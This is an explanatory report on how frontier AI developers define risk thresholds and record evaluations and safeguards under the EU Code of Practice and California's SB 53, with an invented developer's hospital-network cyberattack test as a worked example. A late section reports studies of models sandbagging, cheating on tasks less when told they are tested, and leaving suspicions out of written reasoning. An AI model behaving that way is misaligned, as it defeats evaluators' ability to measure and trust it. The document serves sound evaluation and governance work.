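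Most developers therefore use capability as a proxy for risk. This is reasonable if they document why the capability would lead to the harm, because otherwise nobody can tell when it has stopped being a good proxy.

### Tiers and early warnings

A developer that uses a single threshold has to define only one boundary and prepare one set of protections. Using several tiers lets it match protections to the level of danger, but it then has to define every boundary, including those for models that do not exist yet.

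An early-warning level is useful under either design, because safeguards take time to build and a model can improve a lot between tests. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its main levels. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model had not reached the main level.

The distance between the warning and the real threshold should depend on how long the developer needs to prepare. Suppose Tarnwood needs six months to build its safeguards, and the success rate of its models on the relevant test has been rising by five percentage points a month. The warning then has to be set at least 30 points below the threshold, so if the threshold is 50 percent, the warning should be at 20 percent or lower. If progress speeds up, a warning at 20 percent will come too late.

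### What the Code and SB 53 ask for in writing

The Code of Practice has the more detailed rules. A signatory's framework must explain how the company will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, including cyber offence, it must define tiers of risk. The tiers must:

- describe model capabilities, though they may also take in risk estimates or a model's tendency to behave in certain ways;
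- be measurable;
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The signatory must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify that method. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for the model improving after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for people getting around the safeguards. In the framework, the signatory must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached.

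The Code sets no threshold itself, so two signatories could choose very different ones. But it requires tiers to be measurable, so a developer can't define a tier as "significant help" to attackers without explaining how it would measure that help. It also requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, so a developer whose model reaches its top tier has to write a new one.

SB 53 addresses thresholds in one clause. A large developer's framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but the clause does not require thresholds to be tiered or measurable, to include a margin, or to be justified.

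SB 53 gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep thresholds vague, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework and a 50 percent pass mark is easier to enforce than a phrase like "significant help". But Tarnwood has to be specific in Europe anyway because it signed the Code. If it published vaguer thresholds in California, it would have to explain the difference to anyone who saw both documents.

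### How six companies write theirs

Companies often revise their thresholds, so a comparison needs to give the date of each version it uses. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

| Developer and version | Levels | What puts a model at a level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | Capability. High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open unprecedented new ones |
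| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds below them | Capability, described by the harm it would add. For cyberattacks: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, February 2025 | Moderate, High and Critical | Outcome in a proposed setting. Critical: the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta could not mitigate the risk |
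| NVIDIA, 2025 | Numerical risk scores | A mixture of the model's capability, the scope of its use and its autonomy |
| xAI, August 2025 | Pass marks on benchmarks | Behaviour with safeguards on. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A separate threshold for each threat | Mostly capability, with a description of the people the model would help |

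OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its High level for cyberattacks covers a model that could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The description is concrete enough to design a test around, but testers still have to decide how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is. Applying Google DeepMind's wording takes even more judgment, because someone has to estimate expected harm.

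Meta starts with a catastrophe and works backwards to what a model would need to contribute to it. This keeps the focus on real harm, but a dangerous model could be rated below Critical if Meta overestimated its safeguards. NVIDIA's scores look more exact, but someone still has to decide what score each level of autonomy gets.

xAI's threshold is the easiest to check, since anyone with the same list of requests could count the answers. It also shows how little a precise number can mean. If a model answers 4 percent of restricted requests, it passes. Someone who asked 20 times, with an independent 4 percent chance each time, would have a 56 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Repeated requests are not really independent, but people who want dangerous information do rephrase and try again. xAI set another pass mark on a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. A model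 could lie almost half the time and still pass.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most careful descriptions of the people involved. A model reaches the lower of the policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. According to the policy's notes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, "few" means something like hundreds, and the comparison is with a world where the best available AI models are those of 2023.

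The policy does not name the test or the score that would show that a model had reached either threshold. A reader can therefore understand quite precisely what Anthropic fears, but cannot check whether a given model is there. (Its threshold for automated AI research does include a number, a doubling of the rate of progress.)

### The baseline

Anthropic compares a model's help with a 2023 baseline, but other developers use different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum found that in mid-2025 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all compared a model with what people could already get elsewhere. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than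 the rival.

A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls risk creep. Suppose a company's threshold is a five-point rise in a novice's chance of success over what is already available. Ten models appear one after another, and each adds three points. None crosses the threshold, yet the novice's chance of success has risen by 30 points. With a fixed baseline, the second model would have crossed the threshold, because the total rise would have been six points.

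The Forum objects that fixed baselines could hold back careful companies, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Both points are fair, but they are more relevant to what a company should do after a model crosses a threshold than to whether the model has crossed it. Tarnwood can keep a fixed baseline for measuring danger and separately record how much of the danger comes from other companies' models.

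### Tarnwood's threshold, filled in

A checkable threshold needs nine entries. The table shows what Tarnwood might write, and every detail in it is invented.

| Entry | What Tarnwood writes |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A criminal group uses the model to take over hospital networks and lock their systems for ransom, which delays urgent care |
| Actor | Up to three people with ordinary computing degrees, $20,000 and three months, who use the model through a paid account |
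| Baseline | What the same people could do with the tools and AI models on sale on 31 December 2024 |
| Measure | The share of attempts in which the model, starting with one stolen staff password, gains full control of a 30-machine copy of a hospital network. It makes 40 attempts of up to 24 hours each, with no human help |
| Decision rule | The model crosses the threshold at 50% and the early-warning level at 20%. Both figures apply to the upper end of a 95% confidence interval |
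| Margin | Security advisers put the real danger point at about 70%. The threshold is 20 points lower because attackers may find better tools and prompts after release |
| Owner | The head of security research applies the rule. Only the chief executive can change it, with written notice to the board |
| Date | Adopted 15 December 2026; next review by 15 June 2027, or sooner if a model reaches the early-warning level |
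| Reason | Below about 70%, the advisers expect such a group to still need an expert to rescue failed attacks. A memo records the evidence and the one adviser who preferred 40% |

The entry for the actor affects almost everything else. A national intelligence service could already break into most hospitals, so the model would add little to its abilities. The same model might greatly improve the chances of three amateurs who could not break in without it. If the record named only "malicious actors", Tarnwood could later choose whichever comparison made the model look safer.

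The record also has to specify the network, the starting point, the time limit and the amount of human help before anyone runs the test. If testers gave the model 1 hour instead of 24, or turned on a better alarm system in the test network, the success rate could fall sharply even though the model hadn't changed.

The margin and the reason are mostly for later readers. Someone who finds "50%" in an old document will want to know whether Tarnwood thought 51% was dangerous or just too close to a level that was. The dissenting adviser's figure is also worth keeping, because if attacks begin at lower success rates than Tarnwood expected, the company will want to know what that adviser had noticed.

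### Three readings of 50 percent

The rule "at least 50 percent of attempts" is incomplete because it can mean three different things. Suppose the model succeeds in 18 of 40 attempts. The observed rate, or point estimate, is 45 percent. With only 40 attempts, luck has a large effect, so statisticians add a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. With Wilson's method, a standard formula for success rates, the 95 percent interval runs from 31 to 60 percent, which includes the 50 percent threshold.

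| The model crosses if… | Successes needed in 40 attempts | Successes needed in 400 attempts | Result at 18 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the upper end of the interval reaches 50% | 14 | 181 | Crossed |
| the observed rate reaches 50% | 20 | 200 | Not crossed |
| the lower end of the interval reaches 50% | 27 | 220 | Not crossed |

A model needs about half as many successes to cross the threshold under the strictest reading as under the most lenient one. A developer that had published only "50 percent" could run the test, see 18 successes, and then, without lying, choose the reading that allowed the launch.

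The choice also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. If the decision is based on the lower end, greater uncertainty makes the model less likely to count as having crossed. A developer that made only three attempts could never find that the model had crossed, because even three successes give a lower end of 44 percent. Using the upper end gives the developer a reason to test more, because a model can count as having crossed when the result is too uncertain. A model that succeeds in 16 of 40 attempts has crossed, but one that succeeds in 40 of 100 has not, though the observed rate is 40 percent both times.

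Tarnwood therefore uses the upper end. It will treat 14 successes in 40 as crossing the threshold and 4 as reaching the early-warning level. It will sometimes build safeguards for a model that did not need them, but when the risk is an attack on hospitals, that seems better than failing to build safeguards that were needed.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for a test network that was easier than a real one or testers who gave the model poor tools. It also describes a single attempt, and criminals can try again. At a true success rate of 20 percent, four independent attempts give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Real defenders might notice the first failed attempt and block later ones, so the right adjustment is unclear. Tarnwood should at least record that its 50 percent figure refers to one attempt and explain why it considers that enough.

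### Numbers or judgment

The obvious objection to a threshold like Tarnwood's is that it will age quickly. Hospitals will change their defences, and attackers may find a route that the test network does not contain. A later model's training data may include descriptions of the test. Within a year, the 50 percent figure could be a precise threshold for something that no longer matters. A fixed figure could also encourage a developer to give a result of 49 percent no further thought.

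Anthropic now says AI is changing too fast for it to say in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. It instead asks for a strong argument that the model is safe, which leaves room for new evidence. It admits that companies may therefore have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

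Developers can use their judgment to be cautious, as they did when they strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025. But another company, or the same company under more pressure, could use the same freedom to decide that the evidence was too weak to act on. Outsiders would struggle to show that this decision was wrong, because they would have no rule to compare it with.

Tarnwood can get most of the benefit of both approaches if it separates the parts that go out of date quickly from the rest. The threat model and the actor belong in the main framework, in words. The test network and the pass mark belong in a dated annex that Tarnwood reviews every six months. When it replaces a test, it can run the old and new versions on the same model, so that nobody can switch to an easier test unnoticed.

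Tarnwood can also allow judgment in only one direction. Its head of security research may decide that a model has crossed the threshold even though its score is too low, but nobody may overrule a score that puts a model over the threshold. If Tarnwood thinks the test overestimates the danger, it has to change the rule openly and explain why.

### Who should set the thresholds

Companies set nearly all of these thresholds today. They know their models best and can rewrite a test in weeks, while a legislature might take years. But they lose money when a model crosses a threshold, so they have a reason to set thresholds high.

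Some of the companies do not want this to last. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments set safety standards and test the most advanced models before release. It also raises the question of whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that the trade-off between risk and benefit needs public debate and input from outside the companies.

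The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide which risks society accepts.

The British government is not currently set up to make those decisions in one place. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology department said that it does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in other departments' areas. The AI Security Institute has the technical knowledge, but it is a research body with no power to regulate. A minister who accepted the committee's argument would first have to decide who should make these decisions.

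*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal that names no author, calls for a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together within six months. They would test it against real incidents and attach required safeguards to each level. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the risk.

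The proposal is based on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. A common scale would make one company's "High" comparable with another's "Critical". But six months is optimistic. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure, and no one has found an equivalent quantity for AI. Training compute is easy to count but, as the legal thresholds show, it is a crude guide to what a model can do.

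One candidate for a checkable threshold comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity and is usually more capable. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise per token (a word or part of a word), where surprise is higher if the model gave the actual token a lower probability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they have met a concrete goal for understanding and monitoring their models.

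Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their plan, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a figure for this limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rule. Of Tarnwood's nine entries, the plan has a measure and a reason but no decision rule, margin or owner.

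Log-perplexity per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total surprise of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,625, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second model looks much more advanced. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. It is, because developers could divide by words instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on the text and the method.

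Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on the post that a developer could deliberately make a model slightly worse at predicting text while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Stein-Perlman added that a limit on the first stage of training wouldn't cover improvements the company makes to the model afterwards, and would rather limit computing power or require a delay before deployment. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives but agreed that a limit on the first stage alone would be "fundamentally insufficient".

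Developers might still use perplexity as a shared early warning that a new model is likely to have abilities nobody has tested for. It cannot replace a threshold like Tarnwood's, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they break into a hospital network, depending on their later training and the tools they have.

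## Recording the risk assessment and the evaluation results

Tarnwood, the invented developer, now has a threshold for cyberattacks and must find out whether its new model crosses it. Tarnwood's record should let a later reader follow the reasoning from the first list of dangers to the final judgment, because test scores alone don't show whether the company tested for the right thing. It should include how the company identified the risks, what threat models it wrote, what it learned from sources other than the model, how the model did in tests, and what the company concluded.

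The Model Report under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must record far more about the risk assessment and evaluation results than California's transparency report must. Anthropic's Risk Report falls between the two. It separates "factual information", such as test results, from the company's conclusions.

| Part of the record | EU Model Report | California transparency report, large developers | Anthropic's Risk Report |
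|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | How the company looked for risks of five broad types | Nothing specific | Criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess |
| Threat models | Results of the risk modelling, and assumptions about how people will use the model | Nothing specific | Each relevant threat model |
| Evidence from outside the model | Any information needed to understand the results | Nothing specific | Other evidence the company considered, as appropriate |
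| Evaluations | All relevant results, with methods, scoring, elicitation, comparisons and sample outputs | A summary of results, and how far outside evaluators took part | Capability and alignment evaluations of each covered model, with results |
| Conclusion | An estimate of each risk, why it is acceptable, and what would undermine that judgment | A summary of the assessment | The risk that remains from each threat, and overall |

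Tarnwood can save itself work by writing the full record for the EU first and then summarising it for California. Starting with the summary would be harder, because details such as the exact tools a tester used are difficult to reconstruct months later.

### Which risks are in and which are out

A signatory to the Code starts by listing risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. To decide which of these are systemic, it considers the nature of each risk, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers the sources of the risk, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave and who will have access to it. Every signatory must treat the four risks specified in the Code as systemic, so Tarnwood has to assess whether its model could help with biological weapons even though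 its main concern is cyberattacks.

The Code calls for a description of this process but not for a list of the risks the company rejected. Tarnwood should keep one anyway, because without it a reader can't tell whether the company rejected a risk or never thought of it. For example, if Tarnwood rejects the risk of harm to users' mental health because it sells the model only to businesses, as a programming tool, the entry should give that reason and the change that would reopen the question, such as the launch of a consumer chatbot.

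### From the threat model to outside evidence

Tarnwood's main threat model is a criminal group that locks a hospital's systems for ransom. The group would have to obtain a staff password, take control of the network, disable the backups, lock the machines and collect the money. Tarnwood's test covers only taking control of the network. If the record doesn't make this clear, a reader could mistake a 30 percent success rate in the test for a 30 percent chance of a successful attack.

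Tarnwood needs other evidence for the remaining steps. The Code calls this model-independent information and suggests methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and studies of rival models. Signatories must use what they learn to design their tests. Incident reports show that criminals can often buy a stolen password, so Tarnwood's test starts with one. Interviews with hospital security managers suggest that staff sometimes notice an intruder within hours. The test network has no staff, so the test probably overstates the danger in that respect.

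The record should give the source and date of each of these facts. If hospitals later improve their defences, Tarnwood will know which part of its reasoning to revisit and may not have to run the model again.

### What an evaluation entry needs

Each entry should give enough detail for another team to judge the test and, ideally, repeat it. The table shows an entirely fictional example, Tarnwood's entry for the hospital test.

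| Entry | What Tarnwood writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model take full control of a copy of a hospital network, starting with one stolen password? |
| Model version | The version saved on 8 January 2027 |
| Safeguards | Off. This version has no training to refuse requests, and the team removed all filters |
| Elicitation | Two engineers spent 15 working days improving the prompts and tools on a separate practice network. They did not train the model further |
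| Tools and budget | A command line, common security tools and a file for notes; up to 24 hours and $400 of computing per attempt |
| Tasks and attempts | One network of 30 machines; 40 attempts, each with a different staff password |
| Human baseline | Four teams of three computing graduates, with tools and AI models from December 2024. None succeeded in two weeks |
| Earlier model | The previous model, finished in September 2026, succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with the same set-up |
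| Scoring | A program checks for administrator control of all 30 machines. Partial control counts as failure. A tester reads every transcript |
| Testers and dates | Five members of the security research team, 11 January to 5 February 2027 |
| Result | 11 successes in 40 attempts |
| Known flaws | The network crashed during two attempts, which count as failures. The network has no human defenders. The model raised the possibility of a test in 9 transcripts |

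Tarnwood turned the safeguards off because the threshold concerns what the model can do. A separate test, with the safeguards on, should show how well they work. If the entry did not record whether the safeguards were on, a low score could mean that the model was incapable or that it was capable but refused. The Code requires a Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model.

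All four teams in the human baseline failed, which suggests that such teams rarely succeed, but the 95 percent confidence interval for their success rate runs from 0 to 49 percent. The teams also had only two weeks, while the criminals in the threat model have three months. Tarnwood can say that the model did something these teams could not do, but it can't reliably estimate how much the model helps.

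The dates matter because rushed testers miss things. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, including time to design or adapt the test, fix it, run it and analyse the results. Tarnwood's test took exactly that long. The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from showing the AI Office only its most reassuring transcripts, though five samples from 40 attempts could easily miss a rare but important behaviour. The company must also include any transcript that materially affects its understanding of a risk.

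### STREAM and what companies publish

The most detailed public checklist for such entries is STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't cover experiments that measure how much a model helps people, or open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave. The authors expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

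STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to the threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Most of Tarnwood's entries correspond to one of them. STREAM also asks for several things missing from Tarnwood's table:

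- an example question or task, with a response;
- results under other test conditions;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release;
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently. All three authors then settled the disagreements and sent the scores to the companies for comment before finalising them.

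Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. But the reports had different strengths, and no single test came close to meeting all 16. The best-documented tests in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports met 11 criteria at least partly, and those in the Google DeepMind report met 5. Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. The Gemini report, for instance, compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which is much more alarming than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini.

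None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would abandon its conclusion. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but without an example a reader can't tell whether answering them takes simple facts or difficult planning. A company may have good reason to hide dangerous questions, and STREAM allows this if an independent third party sees the details and confirms them in the published report.

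The study is small, and its authors also helped to write STREAM. They chose some of the most detailed reports then available, so typical reports were probably worse. The reports also came out before STREAM did, so companies' reporting may have improved since. The Code now requires signatories to send the AI Office some of the information these reports lacked, including sample outputs, elicitation methods and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, but the public may still not see any of it.

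Newer schemes have a wider scope. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) rates how completely developers and others report evaluations of language models in general, using a community collection of published results. There are plans to connect it to PREP-Eval, a system for registering test plans in advance, and to Audit Cards, which would record how evaluators worked, once those systems are running. Registering a plan makes it harder to change the pass mark after seeing the score. Tarnwood similarly adopted its threshold four weeks before testing began.

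Both STREAM and *Evaluation Cards* measure reporting, so a badly designed test can get a high score if the developer describes it fully. A full description at least lets another expert see that the test was bad.

### Eleven successes in forty attempts

Tarnwood's model succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts, an observed rate of 27.5 percent. STREAM asks for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, and Tarnwood's threshold depends on a 95 percent confidence interval. The company calculates it with Wilson's formula:

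Ends of the interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.275, and n is the number of attempts, 40. For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. Filling in the numbers gives:

(0.275 + 0.048 ± 0.146) ÷ 1.096 = 0.16 and 0.43

The interval therefore runs from about 16 to 43 percent. Its centre is 29.5 percent, slightly above the observed rate, because Wilson's method moves the centre towards 50 percent when the sample is small.

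| Figure used | Value | Early-warning level, 20% | Threshold, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 43% | Reached | Not reached |
| Observed rate | 27.5% | Reached | Not reached |
| Lower end of the interval | 16% | Not reached | Not reached |

The model has reached the early-warning level under Tarnwood's rule, which uses the upper end of the range. It would also have reached that level under a rule that used the observed rate, but not under one that used the lower end. It has not reached the 50 percent threshold under any of the three rules, because even the upper end is 7 points short.

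The result is still closer to the threshold than it looks from the 27.5 percent success rate, because three more successes, for a total of 14, would have put the model over it under Tarnwood's rule. The testers therefore need to look carefully at the 29 failures. Two of them happened when the test network crashed. If the model had succeeded both times, the score would be 13 of 40 and the upper end would be 48 percent. That is still below the threshold, but the model would be over it if one more success had been wrongly scored as a failure.

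The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Tarnwood used the same network every time, so its interval describes the model's chances against that network. Forty more attempts there would narrow the interval but wouldn't help Tarnwood estimate the model's chances against a hospital with different software. If Tarnwood has time for more testing, it would probably learn more from building a second network.

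### The conclusion and its uncertainty

The conclusion should separate what Tarnwood measured from what it inferred, because the inference could be wrong even if the measurement is right. Tarnwood measured the model's success on one network and inferred the danger to hospitals from that result, the incident reports and the interviews.

The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. The estimates can be in words, a matrix or numbers. Tarnwood might put the probability of a serious attack on a hospital using the unprotected model at "low to moderate" and the severity at "high", and explain each choice. A precise percentage would add little, because Tarnwood has no good data on how many criminal groups would attempt one.

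Tarnwood's conclusion could read as follows:

> The model has reached the early-warning level for attacks on hospital networks but has not crossed the threshold. We have moderate confidence in this conclusion and will reconsider it if better tools raise the result to 14 successes in 40, if the model does markedly better on a second network, or if an outside team gets substantially better results. One tester believes the model would already have crossed the threshold with more work on the tools.

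Tarnwood can check the tester's objection. If the tester is right, the company should give elicitation more time in the next assessment.

STREAM also calls for a prediction of how well models will do in the near future. Tarnwood's success rate rose from 7.5 to 27.5 percent in about four months, or five points a month. If that continued, a model would reach 14 successes in 40 about six weeks after this test. Two results are a poor basis for a trend, but Tarnwood assumed the same pace when it set its early-warning level. It also assumed that its safeguards would take six months to build, so on those figures the warning has come too late.

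### Weak elicitation, easy tests and the wrong version

Weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable, so the Code requires signatories to match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the threat model and the tools that people are likely to use with the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that existing assessments may still miss a system's full capabilities. It also finds a significant shortage of tests that are both good enough and widely adopted, which makes models hard to compare.

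One way to judge elicitation is to record how the score changed as the testers worked. On Tarnwood's practice network, the success rate rose from 10 to 25 percent over the engineers' 15 days and was still rising in the last week. That supports the dissenting tester. The criminals in the threat model have three months, so they could probably find further improvements. Tarnwood's safety margin allows for some further improvement, but the company doesn't know whether the margin is large enough.

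Tests can also be too easy to distinguish between strong models. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a virology test in which the model chose a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have tied because they had reached the limit of the easier format. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no sign that o3 had improved on o1 in this skill. An entry should therefore describe any change from the standard version of a test and explain how it might affect the score.

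Test results are also weaker evidence when the company tests one version of a model and releases another. An early version may lack abilities that the model gains in later training. A version with its safeguards on may look harmless until someone finds a way around them. STREAM calls for reports to state the exact version tested and which safeguards were active. If Tarnwood keeps training its model after 8 January, or gives customers better tools than the testers had, the 11 successes will have come from a weaker system than the one it sells. It would then need to repeat at least part of the test before the launch on 15 March.

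### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In tests of dangerous abilities, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The Code requires testers to use techniques that minimise this risk. A model might also behave well in a test of its honesty or caution but badly in ordinary use.

Recent evidence shows that the effect can go in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models working on long tasks for OpenAI. During these tasks, a model had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference,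 but telling it what the test was for made a substantial one. A false explanation moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern from a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task that tempted it to cheat, the model did so in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports this comparison for only one task. The line also revealed that the test was about behaviour, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a model's beliefs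 about the purpose of a test matter most.

Neither experiment measured sandbagging on dangerous tasks, so Tarnwood can't use them to correct its score, but it can check its own transcripts. The model succeeded in 2 of the 9 attempts in which it mentioned a possible test (22 percent) and in 9 of the other 31 (29 percent). With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Forkast reported figures from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. The model voiced suspicion that it was in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or it may have left more of its suspicions out of its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*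 (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what a model is doing, a count like Tarnwood's 9 in 40 will be less informative.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, proposes testing a new model on real conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. This should work best for behaviour that comes up in ordinary use. Tarnwood's customers will rarely have asked its model to take over a hospital, so the company still needs the artificial network. It can make the network more realistic by adding old files and ordinary staff emails and removing obvious signs of a test, and check whether the score changes.

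## Recording mitigations and the risk that remains

The model built by Tarnwood, the invented developer, reached the early-warning level for attacks on hospital networks and fell three successes short of the threshold. Tarnwood plans to start selling the model on 15 March 2027 with its existing safeguards, because stronger ones will take about six months to build. Before sales start, Tarnwood has to write down what each safeguard does, how well it works and how much risk remains.

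### One entry for each safeguard

The record should separately list limits on the model's behaviour, limits on who can use it, and security for its weights, because they stop different attackers. Even a perfect filter, for example, would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

The table shows part of Tarnwood's record, all of it invented.

| Entry | Filters on requests and answers | Account checks | Weight security |
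|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | Criminals with a paid account ask the model to take over a hospital network | The same group opens a new account whenever Tarnwood closes one | A group steals the weights and runs the model without safeguards |
| In force since | 22 February 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 10 January 2027 |
| Where it applies | All customer traffic, but not the internal coding tool | All paid accounts | The main computing centre, but not the backup site |
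| Test | Each filter separately, on 2,000 harmful examples | Ten staff with closed accounts tried to open new ones | A security firm spent four weeks trying to copy a dummy file |
| Result | The request filter missed 1%, the answer filter 10% | Three of the ten succeeded | The firm failed from outside but succeeded with an employee's laptop |
| Known limits | Weaker when users split an attack into ordinary-looking steps | Cannot detect a stolen identity with valid documents | Would not stop a national intelligence service |
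| Owner | Head of safeguards | Head of customer accounts | Head of information security |

Each entry starts with a route to harm because it is hard to judge a safeguard without knowing what it is for. In a 2025 comparison of frameworks, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI mentioned safety training, system prompts and filters but did not connect them to its thresholds. Anthropic did better in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic named the mitigating factors for each of eight routes to harm and estimated each factor's strength.

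Developers can easily forget to record where a safeguard applies. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers (automatic filters) that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. During those eleven months, someone who saw the classifiers on a list of controls would have had no reason to suspect that they did not cover these chats.

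The date recorded for a safeguard shows whether it exists yet. Tarnwood's stronger safeguards will not be ready until about August, so it cannot count them towards a release in March. If Anthropic departs in a noteworthy way from the mitigations described in a Risk Report, it has to track and report the change, usually in the next Risk Report.

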